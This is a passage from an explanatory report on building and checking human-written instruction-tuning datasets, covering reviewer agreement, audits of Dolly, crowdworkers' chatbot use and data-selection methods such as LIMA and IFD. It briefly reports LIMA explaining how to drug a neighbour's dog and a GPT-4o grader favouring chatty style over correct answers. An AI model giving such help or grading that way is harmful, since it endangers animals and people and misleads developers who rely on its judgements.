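| What a passage refers to: "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

With examples, the students also used fewer patterns, four instead of ten for the first task and five instead of nine for the second. The group was very small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the effect was large in both tasks. The 38% suggests that some of the repetition came from the task itself. The experiment covered only questions, but writers probably imitate sample responses too, and the model can then learn any habits they pick up.

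Parmar and colleagues recommend using many varied examples, or showing each writer a different random selection from a growing pool. More examples alone may not help much. In the five datasets where crowdworkers amplified the pattern, the instructions contained 12 examples on average, compared with about eight across all the instruction sets in the study. Removing the examples altogether would be risky for a project like Aya, where some volunteers didn't know what a prompt was.

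PLLuM told annotators to rephrase successive questions on the same topic. But it also suggested that people who ran out of ideas for dialogues look at sample dialogues or their own earlier work, which could lead to repetition. It encouraged them to choose subjects they knew and didn't need to research much. This saves time, but it can tilt a collection towards its writers' interests, and PLLuM's writers were mostly humanities graduates. The released sample is mixed evidence of such a tilt, with 50 pairs on literature, 8 on physics and 7 on chemistry, but 78 on biology.

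### When the rules change

Annotators often discover problems that the people who wrote the guidelines did not foresee. OpenAI amended its instructions when they turned out to be confusing or inconsistent, and PLLuM adjusted its guidelines throughout the project. OpenAssistant invited volunteers to propose changes on GitHub, a website for shared software projects. New rules improve only the pairs that people write afterwards.

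Suppose a team writing 10,000 pairs about common medicines decides, after the first 4,000, that responses no longer need a warning. If nobody revises the early pairs and nothing in the prompts distinguishes them from the later ones, a model that matches the frequencies in its data will add the old warning about 40% of the time. Deleting the early pairs would remove 40% of the collection. Revising them at ten minutes each would take about 670 hours.

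Aya's volunteers could edit each other's pairs. The project's campaign for longer responses began halfway through the year, and Singh and colleagues report that responses in the edited versions of volunteers' original pairs were 40% longer on average. The finished dataset contains 43,641 of these revisions and all the originals, so a model trained on the whole dataset learns from both the short response and its longer replacement.

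Halfway through its contest, Databricks began letting employees answer questions that colleagues had submitted, provided they rephrased the questions and chose ones they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. This presumably made it easier to take part, because writers no longer had to think of their own questions. It also meant that the same question could appear twice in different words.

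OpenAI changed the labels that annotators attached to prompts and responses. At first, annotators marked whether a model's response was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how someone would use the response. OpenAI replaced the label with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. The prompt labels also changed, and annotators did not fill in all the missing labels. Of the 11 prompt labels that Ouyang and colleagues report, only three have figures for every part of the SFT and reward-model data. The label for requests for advice, for example, has a figure only for the test prompts, so nobody could use it to find such requests in the training data.

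## How are the pairs checked, and what gets past the checks?

Writers misread guidelines, forget them and make ordinary mistakes, so most projects also have reviewers who accept, reject or correct the pairs that others have written. A reviewer can quickly see whether a quiz has five questions or an email has a greeting. Deciding whether an answer is true and good enough is harder, and for most prompts the reviewer has no reference answer to compare it with.

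### Checking without an answer key

Two annotators can both answer a prompt well and still show almost no agreement when software compares their texts. Suppose a prompt asks for an email telling a landlord that the boiler has broken. One annotator writes three polite sentences asking for a repair this week. Another describes the fault, gives the date it started and lists times when a plumber could come. A landlord could act on either email, but the two may not share a sentence.

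For this reason Pęzik and colleagues did not use inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often annotators give the same judgement on the same item. They argue that agreement scores suit labelling and rating, where the possible outcomes are fixed, but not most of the writing in an instruction collection. The argument applies to the writers but not to the reviewers, since two people who read the boiler emails can agree or disagree about whether each is acceptable and which is better. PLLuM could have given some pairs to two reviewers and compared their verdicts.

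Short factual questions are easier to check. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes a test set in which every question should have a single, indisputable answer. Software flagged questions that broke this rule, writers revised them, and two people had to agree on each answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions. Automatic grading marked 56 of these answers as wrong, and the researchers read all 56. Fifteen were actually right, seven were incomplete, and six contradicted the source the person had cited. The remaining 28 revealed faults in the data, an error rate of 2.8%. This method would not work for the boiler emails, because there is no single correct email to compare a third annotator's version against.

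### Agreement and chance

Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 pairs. Each accepts 180 and rejects 20, and they agree on 170 pairs, or 85%.

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 165 | 15 |
| First reviewer rejects | 15 | 5 |

Two people who accept nine pairs in ten will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. The probability that both accept a pair by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that both reject it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

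$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows why 0.17 is a poor result. The second reviewer accepts 15 of the 20 pairs that the first rejects. If only one reviewer reads each pair, whether a doubtful pair is accepted depends mostly on which reviewer reads it.

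Kappa also depends on how often reviewers reject pairs. If each reviewer had rejected half the pairs and they had still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70. A low kappa can therefore be partly due to a collection having few bad pairs, so a project that publishes kappa should also publish the underlying counts.

OpenAI's screened annotators agreed 72.6% of the time when ranking model responses, but this figure does not measure how similar their demonstrations were. If annotators must choose the better of two responses and cannot declare a tie, chance agreement is 50%. On that assumption, 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, much better than the two reviewers' 0.17, even though the reviewers' raw agreement was higher.

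Clear guidelines reduce disagreement but do not remove it. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten professional annotators seven labelling tasks. All ten first tried about 50 items from each task and asked about anything unclear, and the researchers revised the guidelines in response. Five annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items per task. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, ranged from 0.39 to 0.84. The highest figure came from a task with 31 categories of billing situation, and the lowest from a yes-or-no question about the privacy of medical information. The amount of judgement each decision required evidently mattered more than the number of options.

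Reviewing an instruction pair is also a yes-or-no decision that requires a lot of judgement. Ke and colleagues point out that some disagreement comes from different but reasonable readings of the guidelines. A project that discarded every pair its reviewers disagreed about would remove many faulty pairs, but also good answers on contested subjects.

### Senior reviewers

At PLLuM, a senior annotator reviewed every pair and told the writer about any problems. This is the most thorough design, and the feedback also trains the writers. However, at five minutes a pair, reviewing all 47,295 human-written pairs would take one person about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

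A single careful reader still misses a lot. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. People who also saw criticisms written by a language model found about 50% more flaws, though they may still have missed some. This held for summaries written by people and by models. The summaries were no longer than a paragraph, and readers could compare them with the original passage. Someone reviewing an answer about tax law has more to verify and must find the sources first.

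Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Assisted readers found these flaws 50% more often than unassisted readers did. A project could test its own reviewers the same way, even when the writers' tasks have no answer key, by mixing pairs with known faults into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch.

### Review by other volunteers

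Aya could not pay senior reviewers in 65 languages, so its volunteers checked one another's work through a process called find, fix and verify. One volunteer wrote a pair, another rated it and edited the prompt or the response, and others judged the edited version.

This design requires several active people in each language. Zulu and Sindhi each had only one active volunteer, so no second speaker corrected anything. A check would have been most useful in these languages, since one person's misunderstanding could affect every pair.

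Singh and colleagues found that volunteers tended to approve longer pairs. The correlation between length and approval was weak (0.27), with length accounting for about 7% of the variation. Longer answers may well have been better, but the project had also urged volunteers to write at length, and a hurried reviewer can mistake length for effort.

Aya released an edited pair only if the edit distances between the old and new prompt and between the old and new response added up to at least five. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The rule keeps out copies that differ only by a comma, but it also discards some valuable corrections. Changing a wrong year from 1906 to 1903 takes one edit, and changing "yes" to "no" takes three. Aya kept all the original pairs, so if a volunteer made only one of these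 corrections, the dataset would include the wrong answer but not the corrected one.

### Labels, points and moderators

OpenAssistant divided checking into small tasks, as it did with writing. Volunteers labelled messages as spam, marked breaches of the guidelines such as hate speech or personal information, and rated qualities such as helpfulness on a five-point scale. The software removed messages that several people had marked as spam, and moderators looked at messages that broke the other rules. Several volunteers had to check each opening prompt before anyone could reply to it, because a bad prompt could waste dozens of later contributions.

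Besides tying writers' points to other volunteers' ratings, Kilcher and colleagues gave moderators a private leaderboard, the Trollboard, which listed the users with the most reports, negative labels and low votes. The project had far more users than moderators, and the list showed moderators whose activity to check first.

When several people ranked the replies to a message, the software merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's voting method. The basic method compares replies two at a time, accepts the largest majorities first and ignores any majority that contradicts those already accepted. If nine people rank three replies, seven might prefer B to C, six A to B, and five C to A. These majorities form a circle, so the method drops the smallest and ranks the replies A, B, C. The dataset then ranks A first, although five of the nine people preferred C to A.

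The checks removed some offensive material. The community had deleted 3,422 (4.6%) of the 74,781 messages in a sample. Software for detecting toxic language gave the deleted messages an average obscenity score of 1.97%, compared with 0.57% for those that stayed. Even the deleted messages scored low, so most were probably not toxic. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that some contained factual errors or poor grammar, and others were deleted because they replied to a deleted message. The toxicity scores don't measure how many false statements the volunteers missed.

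### Gold items and shared tasks

Companies that buy labels often use gold items, a small set of examples that researchers have carefully labelled themselves. Every annotator receives some gold items without knowing which ones they are, and some ordinary items go to several annotators. The company then compares each person's answers with the gold labels and with their colleagues' answers. OpenAI used the same idea to screen contractors before hiring them.

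Anthropic tried to adapt these methods to open-ended conversation and largely gave up. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the better of two responses at each turn. Other workers reviewed the conversations, but agreement between the original worker and the reviewer was a poor guide to a conversation's quality. Workers who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because it was harder to choose between two sophisticated responses. Dismissing the workers with the lowest scores would therefore have removed some of the most interesting ones.

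The researchers next tested whether people who reviewed well also wrote good conversations. Again the scores didn't match their own impressions from reading samples. They settled for reading some of the conversations by the roughly 20 workers who produced about 80% of the data, looking for sophistication and variety. On a sample of comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

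Anthropic's crowdworkers produced preference data rather than demonstrations, but instruction pairs would have a similar problem, because difficult prompts lead to more disagreement about the answers. Reading samples for sophistication also misses some faults. The crowdworkers often preferred responses containing broken web addresses, even though Anthropic had told them to reward honesty and they could have found the mistake in seconds by opening the link.

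### What gets through

Some faults are visible in a single pair, while others appear only when someone compares many pairs.

| Fault | Example | Where a reviewer could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Dolly: Rio de Janeiro is the capital of Brazil | in the pair, with a reference source |
| Misread passage | Dolly: the wrong man as the oldest in a list with birth years | in the pair |
| Vague or incomplete prompt | Dolly: a request to sort "these states", with no states listed | in the pair |
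| Misunderstood format | Aya: extracts from texts as prompts and their continuations as responses | in the pair, more clearly across one writer's work |
| Near-duplicate | Aya: an original and its lightly edited version | across pairs |
| Copied text | OpenAssistant: possible automated entries | by comparison with outside texts |
| Too few writers | Aya: one volunteer's work as the whole Sindhi collection | across pairs |

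Factual errors get through because checking facts takes time and a confident wrong answer reads like a right one. Incomplete prompts are easier to notice, but a reviewer who reads the response first may fill in what is missing without realising it. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) lists many such failures in other instruction collections. One prompt was to name the species of a bird in a picture, but there was no picture. Some responses gave a three-letter abbreviation when the prompt required two letters, or gave code for calculating an average instead of the average itself.

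Even experts looking for such errors overlooked them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared versions of Super-Natural Instructions, a collection converted from existing datasets, from before and after its final peer review. The answers had changed in 455 of 1,613 tasks. Three experts examined the changes, and all three agreed in only 17 tasks that at least 90% of the changed examples had contained errors. The experts sometimes missed crucial details and changed their minds after discussing the examples. The researchers therefore decided by discussion instead of a vote, but then they could no longer measure agreement reliably.

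One Aya contributor submitted 3,684 extracts with their continuations because of a simple misunderstanding. Singh and colleagues note that an instruction such as "Complete the following partial extract of text" would have made the format suitable. A reviewer who saw only one of these items might have thought it odd but harmless. A reviewer who saw the first 20 together would have noticed the pattern and could have written to the contributor before the other 3,664 arrived.

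Near-duplicates, such as Aya's revised pairs and their originals, can all be good pairs, but the repetition gives some subjects more weight than the number of different prompts would suggest. Similarly, every pair by a prolific writer may be good enough to accept, while the collection as a whole contains too much of that person's vocabulary and interests. Reviewers can find this problem by counting pairs per writer, but not by reviewing each pair separately.

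Copying is harder to detect because the original text may be anywhere. A search can find a passage taken word for word from a public website, but it is much less likely to find a paraphrase or a page from a private document. Kilcher and colleagues tried hard to keep out copied responses, but they acknowledge that some users may have entered text automatically.

### An audit of Dolly

Because Databricks released the pairs its employees wrote for Dolly, other people could check them for mistakes. *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, by He, Garg and Mueller, describes running software from their company, Cleanlab, on the roughly 15,000 pairs. A language model scored how trustworthy each response was, and they published examples with very low scores.

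Many of the faults are easy to see. One response listed the Siberian Husky, the Alaskan Malamute and the Border Collie as both birds and dogs. Another named Mario Liebers, born in 1960, as the oldest person in a passage that also mentioned Matthias Liebers, born in 1958. In some pairs, part of the prompt seems to have ended up in the response. One prompt asked for "these states" to be sorted by time zone but named no states, and the response was an unsorted list of states. Training on this pair teaches a model to fill in the missing part of the prompt.

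Other examples are less convincing. A Databricks employee answered "Who invented the airplane?" with Santos Dumont, a Brazilian who flew in France in 1906. He et al. mark this as an error and name the Wright brothers, but many Brazilians regard Santos Dumont as the inventor. This example had the lowest score of all those they published. They also correct the date on which "the world" celebrates Hindi Diwas from January 10 to September 14. But January 10 is World Hindi Day and September 14 is the Indian celebration, so the employee was probably right.

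The software also flagged comic insults aimed at people who pour milk before cereal, and a supposedly private phone number, 123-456-7890. In their published corrections, He and colleagues missed a real mistake in a response that sorted animals into mammals and reptiles. They changed "snack" to "snake" but left the cockroach and the caterpillar among the reptiles.

These cases show the limits of using a model's expectations to find errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several versions of the idea. In one, a model trains on the collection for $K$ passes, and software records $q_{k,t}$, the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of a response during pass $k$. For a response of $n$ tokens, the average is

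$$\bar{q} = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{n} q_{k,t}$$

Reviewers then read the responses with the lowest averages first. A typing error or an answer to the wrong question will usually score low, but so may a correct answer that is unusual or comes from a culture with little text in the model's training data. A common misconception may score high. The scores are useful for deciding what to read first, as long as a person makes the final decision.

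This audit doesn't give a reliable error rate for Dolly. Cleanlab's *databricks-dolly-15k-cleaned* contains about 10,800 pairs, so the automatic filter removed about 28%, but that figure includes good pairs flagged by mistake and excludes errors the software missed. Argilla's *Curate an instruction dataset for supervised fine-tuning* describes a separate effort to edit the pairs by hand. Many pairs needed a change, most often to the response. Argilla gave each pair to only one person and counted any difference in the text as a change, so adding a comma counted the same as correcting a factual error.

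Reviewing a random sample would give a better estimate. *SALUS* (2026) describes this approach for BIRD, a set of test questions paired with database queries that are supposed to answer them. Reviewers examined 200 of the 1,534 items in one part of BIRD and found faults in 68, or 34%. With the usual margin for a sample of that size, the rate is between about 27% and 41%. BIRD's owners had meanwhile reviewed the data, but their update left 47 of the 68 faulty items unchanged. Many of the faults got past human review even though these items, unlike most instruction pairs, include queries that a computer can run.

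For Dolly, checking 400 random pairs would be enough to estimate the share of faulty ones to within five percentage points. At five minutes per pair, two reviewers would need about 67 hours between them. They would probably disagree about Santos Dumont, so reporting the result honestly would mean giving separate figures for pairs that both reviewers rejected and pairs that only one rejected.

### When annotators use chatbots

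A developer who pays for human writing may receive text from a chatbot instead. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an earlier summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. From keystroke records and software that classifies text as human or synthetic, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Workers had a reason to use one, because they could earn more by finishing faster.

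A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used a model on a summarising task when nobody had told them whether they could. Asking them not to use one and disabling copy and paste reduced this by about half. Both estimates are dated, and summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot, so they cannot be applied directly to specialists answering hard scientific questions in 2026, who have better chatbots but may also face closer supervision.

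Ordinary review is unlikely to catch the practice. The follow-up found that summaries written with a model's help were of high quality but similar to one another. A reviewer who reads them one at a time sees clear, correct prose and accepts it. When the researchers asked workers not to use models, the summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A project that pays according to reviewers' ratings could therefore reward workers who break its rule against chatbots.

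Keystroke records show whether someone typed a response or pasted it. Neither proves who wrote it, because a careful writer may paste from a word processor and a dishonest one can retype a chatbot's response. Software that classifies finished text also makes mistakes in both directions. The table shows the results for 1,000 responses if a detector catches 80% of chatbot responses and wrongly flags 5% of human ones.

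| Responses actually written by a chatbot | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 35 | 60 | 87% |
| 30 | 24 | about 49 | 6 | 33% |

Where chatbot use is rare, two out of three accusations would be false. The same detector can still give a good estimate of the share of chatbot-written responses in the whole group. If it flags 27.5% of the responses and its error rates are known, the true share $s$ satisfies $0.8s + 0.05(1-s) = 0.275$, so $s$ is 30%. This works only if the error rates hold for the particular task and writers. Pęzik and colleagues observe that people who write instruction pairs have to learn the style of model responses, which could make honest annotators' writing look more like a chatbot's and lead to more false accusations.

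Because detecting chatbot use by individual writers is so uncertain, preventing it matters more. A developer can state the rule against it clearly, block pasting and ask writers to keep their notes and sources. How the developer pays writers probably matters too. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good work from people they could pay by the hour, though people paid by the task produced data much faster. A writer paid by the hour gains less by finishing early, and so has less reason to use a chatbot.

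## How much do bad pairs harm a model, and how many good ones does it need?

Reviewers miss faults in most collections, and every extra pair costs money to write and check. *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment") suggested that developers could ease both problems by training on very few, carefully chosen pairs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta's LLaMA family on exactly 1,000 pairs, with no preference data or reinforcement learning.

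### A thousand pairs

The researchers wrote only 200 of the responses themselves. They took 750 from websites where people write for one another and the other 50 from Super-Natural Instructions.

| Source | Pairs | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
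| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 |

The wikiHow articles are a fifth of the pairs but contain about half of the response tokens because they are so long.

Zhou and colleagues sampled Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, so that smaller sites contributed more than their proportional share. They took the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. Software then discarded answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. The researchers picked the Reddit stories by hand, because popular posts there are often jokes. In the responses they wrote themselves, they kept a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of their prompts were toxic or malicious, and they refused these at least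 in part.

The test used 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of researchers. Crowdworkers saw LIMA's response next to another model's and chose the better one or declared a tie. They judged LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and in 65% for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human preferences. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 synthetic pairs. The comparisons used the versions of the rival models available in April 2023.

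The test prompts were fairly close to the training data. The two groups of researchers had been in contact before they wrote their prompts, and Zhou and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 test prompts they examined had a training example in a related format. LIMA failed on 12% of those 50 prompts. On 20 prompts without a training example in a related format, it failed on 20%.

Zhou and colleagues call their model LIMA less robust than product-grade models, because unlucky sampling or a hostile prompt can often lead to a weak response. LIMA also showed only limited caution after training on thirteen examples of refusal. It responded safely to six of ten malicious prompts, but when a user planned to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

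### Quality, variety and quantity

To find out why so few pairs worked, Zhou and colleagues trained smaller models of seven billion parameters on different sets of pairs. They had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of five responses to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6.

A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about 0.5 points higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. The filters also selected for length and an impersonal tone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better content, though it is often cited as the effect of quality.

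The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange pairs also scored higher than one trained on 2,000 pairs from wikiHow, where the responses were good but every prompt was a "how to" question. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the Stack Exchange prompts, but acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange pairs up to 16-fold did not raise the score.

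A few pairs can make a large difference if they show the model something new. LIMA was trained on 1,000 pairs that included no dialogues, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%.

Meta made a similar choice on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that its developers began with public instruction data but found that much of it lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of these pairs in favour of pairs written by annotators from outside vendors, and the results "notably improved". They stopped at 27,540 pairs. When they compared 180 human responses with samples from the fine-tuned model, the samples were often as good, so they moved more of the annotators' effort to preference data. The switch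 to vendor-written pairs changed the source, style and number of pairs all at once, so we can't tell from it which change helped.

### Format or ability?

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

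The hypothesis fits LIMA's test, in which people judged answers to everyday requests. It does less well when answers can be marked right or wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing numbers of pairs for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Performance $P$ rose with the number of pairs $D$ roughly as

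$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. Under this rule, every doubling of the data multiplies performance by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, for example, each doubling would raise accuracy by about 15% in relative terms. The pattern can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but it held up to the several thousand pairs they had for each task.

They also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling with more examples.

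In another comparison, Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 pairs and another on 1,000 pairs from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's grading prompt, it chose the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. The grading evidently gave more weight to a pleasant chat style than to correct answers. LIMA's ablations relied on similar grading, so they could easily have missed gains in accuracy from more data.

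The 14.7% figure may exaggerate the difference in ability, because only the mathematics copy was trained to set out solutions in the form the test expects. But the steady fall in reasoning errors is hard to explain by format. All three researchers were also working at Scale AI, which benefits if developers believe they need more training data.

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the amount of information needed to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they measure

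$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain training pairs, changes to the parameters or just a prompt. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong performance from a model with billions of parameters.

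On this definition, the hypothesis can be consistent with the evidence from Raghavendra and colleagues, since a model may need thousands of examples to find a small change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the finished program, not the data used to find it, so a 151-kilobyte change to a model's parameters could come from training on a much larger collection. A developer therefore can't learn much from their measure about how many pairs to buy. The older results are more useful for that decision. Around a thousand varied pairs can teach a strong base model to respond like an assistant, while accuracy on a difficult skill can keep improving with many thousands more. Teaching a model new facts is a separate problem.

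### Letting software choose

Zhou and colleagues found that writing and selecting good pairs by hand took a lot of work. Many developers instead use software to choose pairs from a large pool, and there are several ways to do this.

In model grading, a language model scores each pair, and the developer keeps those above a cutoff. AlpaGasus, for example, contains about 9,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 pairs. GPT-4o's preference for the less accurate mathematics model suggests that model grading can be biased towards a pleasant style.

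Difficulty scores look for pairs that a model has yet to learn. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, describe a common one, instruction-following difficulty (IFD):

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Suppose a response has an average loss of 2.0 on its own and 1.5 after the prompt. Its IFD is $e^{1.5}/e^{2.0}$, or about 0.61, so the prompt makes the response much easier to predict. If the loss only falls to 1.9, the IFD is about 0.90. The method gives priority to pairs that score just below 1, on the theory that the model still has trouble producing the response from the prompt. But a response unrelated to its prompt will also score near 1.

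Lei and colleagues therefore measure the reverse, which is how much the response helps a model predict the prompt. If it helps very little, that suggests a mismatch, but if it helps a lot, that can mean the response just repeats the prompt.

Similarity methods start with a few dozen or a few hundred examples of the tasks the developer cares about. Software converts every pair into a list of numbers and picks the pairs whose numbers are closest to those of the examples. Diversity sampling is meant to cover many kinds of request, for instance by taking the same number of pairs from each source.

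Researchers had mostly tested such methods by choosing about 10,000 pairs from pools of 100,000 to 200,000. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), Ivison, Zhang and colleagues used a pool of 5.8 million, which is closer to what developers of open models work with. They chose 326,000 pairs with each method, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each set, and ran seven tests on each model.

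| Method | Average of seven tests | Reading comprehension | Chat, graded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score (IFD) | 35.7 | 17.0 | 57.4 |
| Random | 44.5 | 81.5 | 33.9 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 | 87.9 | 43.2 |
| Mixture chosen by people (Tülu 2) | 49.5 | 86.9 | 54.4 |
| Similarity to target tasks (RDS+) | 50.9 | 89.0 | 45.6 |

Random selection balanced across sources, a very simple form of diversity sampling, scored three points higher than plain random selection. Selecting by difficulty score gave the best chat results in the table but severely hurt reading comprehension. Only two of the automatic methods, both based on similarity, beat balanced random selection. The better one, RDS+, roughly matched training on the full pool when it selected 6% of the pairs, and slightly beat it when it selected more than a million. RDS+ needs examples of the target tasks,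 though examples from a separate set of difficult user requests worked nearly as well.

Other researchers also found random choice hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested methods that score pairs without an outside model on two collections of a million or more pairs. Almost none clearly beat random choice, and variety mattered more than the quality scores. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, found that a method that succeeded in one setting often failed in another, and that selecting pairs could cost more than training on all of them.

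The newest methods may do better, but the margins are small. Lei and colleagues selected a quarter of about 310,000 synthetic programming pairs, trained a model on them and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The model solved 77.4% of the problems, compared with 76.8% when the pairs were selected by RDS+, 73.8% when they were selected at random and 72.0% when they were selected by IFD. Training on all the pairs gave 78.1%, which is one more problem solved than with Lei and colleagues' method and two more than with RDS+.

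All these pools are mostly synthetic or converted pairs, with many duplicates and a lot of noise. A project with 15,000 pairs from paid writers has less to gain from discarding most of its data.

### The share of the text that is answer

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, asked which simple measurements identify useful pairs. They compared four:

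- total length
- response ratio, the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens
- similarity in meaning between prompt and response
- how rare the words in the response are

For each measurement, they sorted the pairs into low, middle and high bins with about the same number of tokens in each, and trained a separate model on each bin. They did this with two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two collections (Natural Instructions and FLAN), for a total of 48 training runs. Each run started from a random tenth of a collection, or about 275,000 pairs.

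Response ratio was the most reliable predictor. In every combination of model and collection, models trained on its high bin reached lower perplexity on held-out pairs than those trained on its other bins. Similarity in meaning also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but the high-similarity bin there contained 49% of the pairs with the highest response ratios. On FLAN, the middle similarity bin did best, and it also contained 49% of the pairs with the highest response ratios. The middle bin's advantage disappeared when Necula and colleagues removed the pairs with high response ratios from FLAN. Removing the pairs with high similarity hardly changed the results for response ratio.

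A fairly mundane explanation is that FLAN's bins had equal numbers of tokens but offered very unequal amounts to learn from, because only the response normally counts in the loss. In the high bin, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median response had 24.5. In the other two bins, the median prompt had 113.5 tokens and the median response had 3. Judging by these medians, responses make up about 36% of the tokens in the high bin and under 3% in the others. Many of the low-ratio responses were a single word, such as "positive" for a Yelp review. A developer who commissions full answers from people will have few such pairs.

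The evidence from the models' answers is also weaker than the perplexity results. Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers to 100 held-out prompts from 1 to 10, and the scores for the different bins overlapped heavily, although the high-ratio bin's scores tended to be higher. Perplexity is an uncertain substitute for such grades. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues saw perplexity on held-out text get worse as the model's responses got better, and they chose the final version by reading its output. Necula and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

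### Three kinds of fault

Selection methods treat quality as a single scale, but faults differ in what they teach.

| Fault | Example | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Annotators misremember a date, each in a different way | Probability spreads over many wrong dates |
| Systematic errors | Annotators copy the same wrong date from one source | The model learns that date |
| Inconsistency between writers | Half the annotators add a medical warning and half don't | The model adds the warning unpredictably |

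Suppose ten annotators answer the same question about a date and only four are right. If the other six all give different dates, a model that matches these proportions will assign the right date a probability of 40% and each wrong one 10%. Software that always picks the most likely answer will then be right every time. If the six all give the same wrong date, that date gets 60%, and the same software will always be wrong. If the software instead samples from the model's probabilities, it will be wrong 60% of the time in both cases.

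Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, compared two kinds of bad responses. They fine-tuned 12 small chat models, with 270 million to four billion parameters, on 11,265 pairs in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the responses were bad. In one version, the bad responses came from other, randomly chosen pairs. In the other, a language model had written responses that kept the form of the request but contradicted its content.

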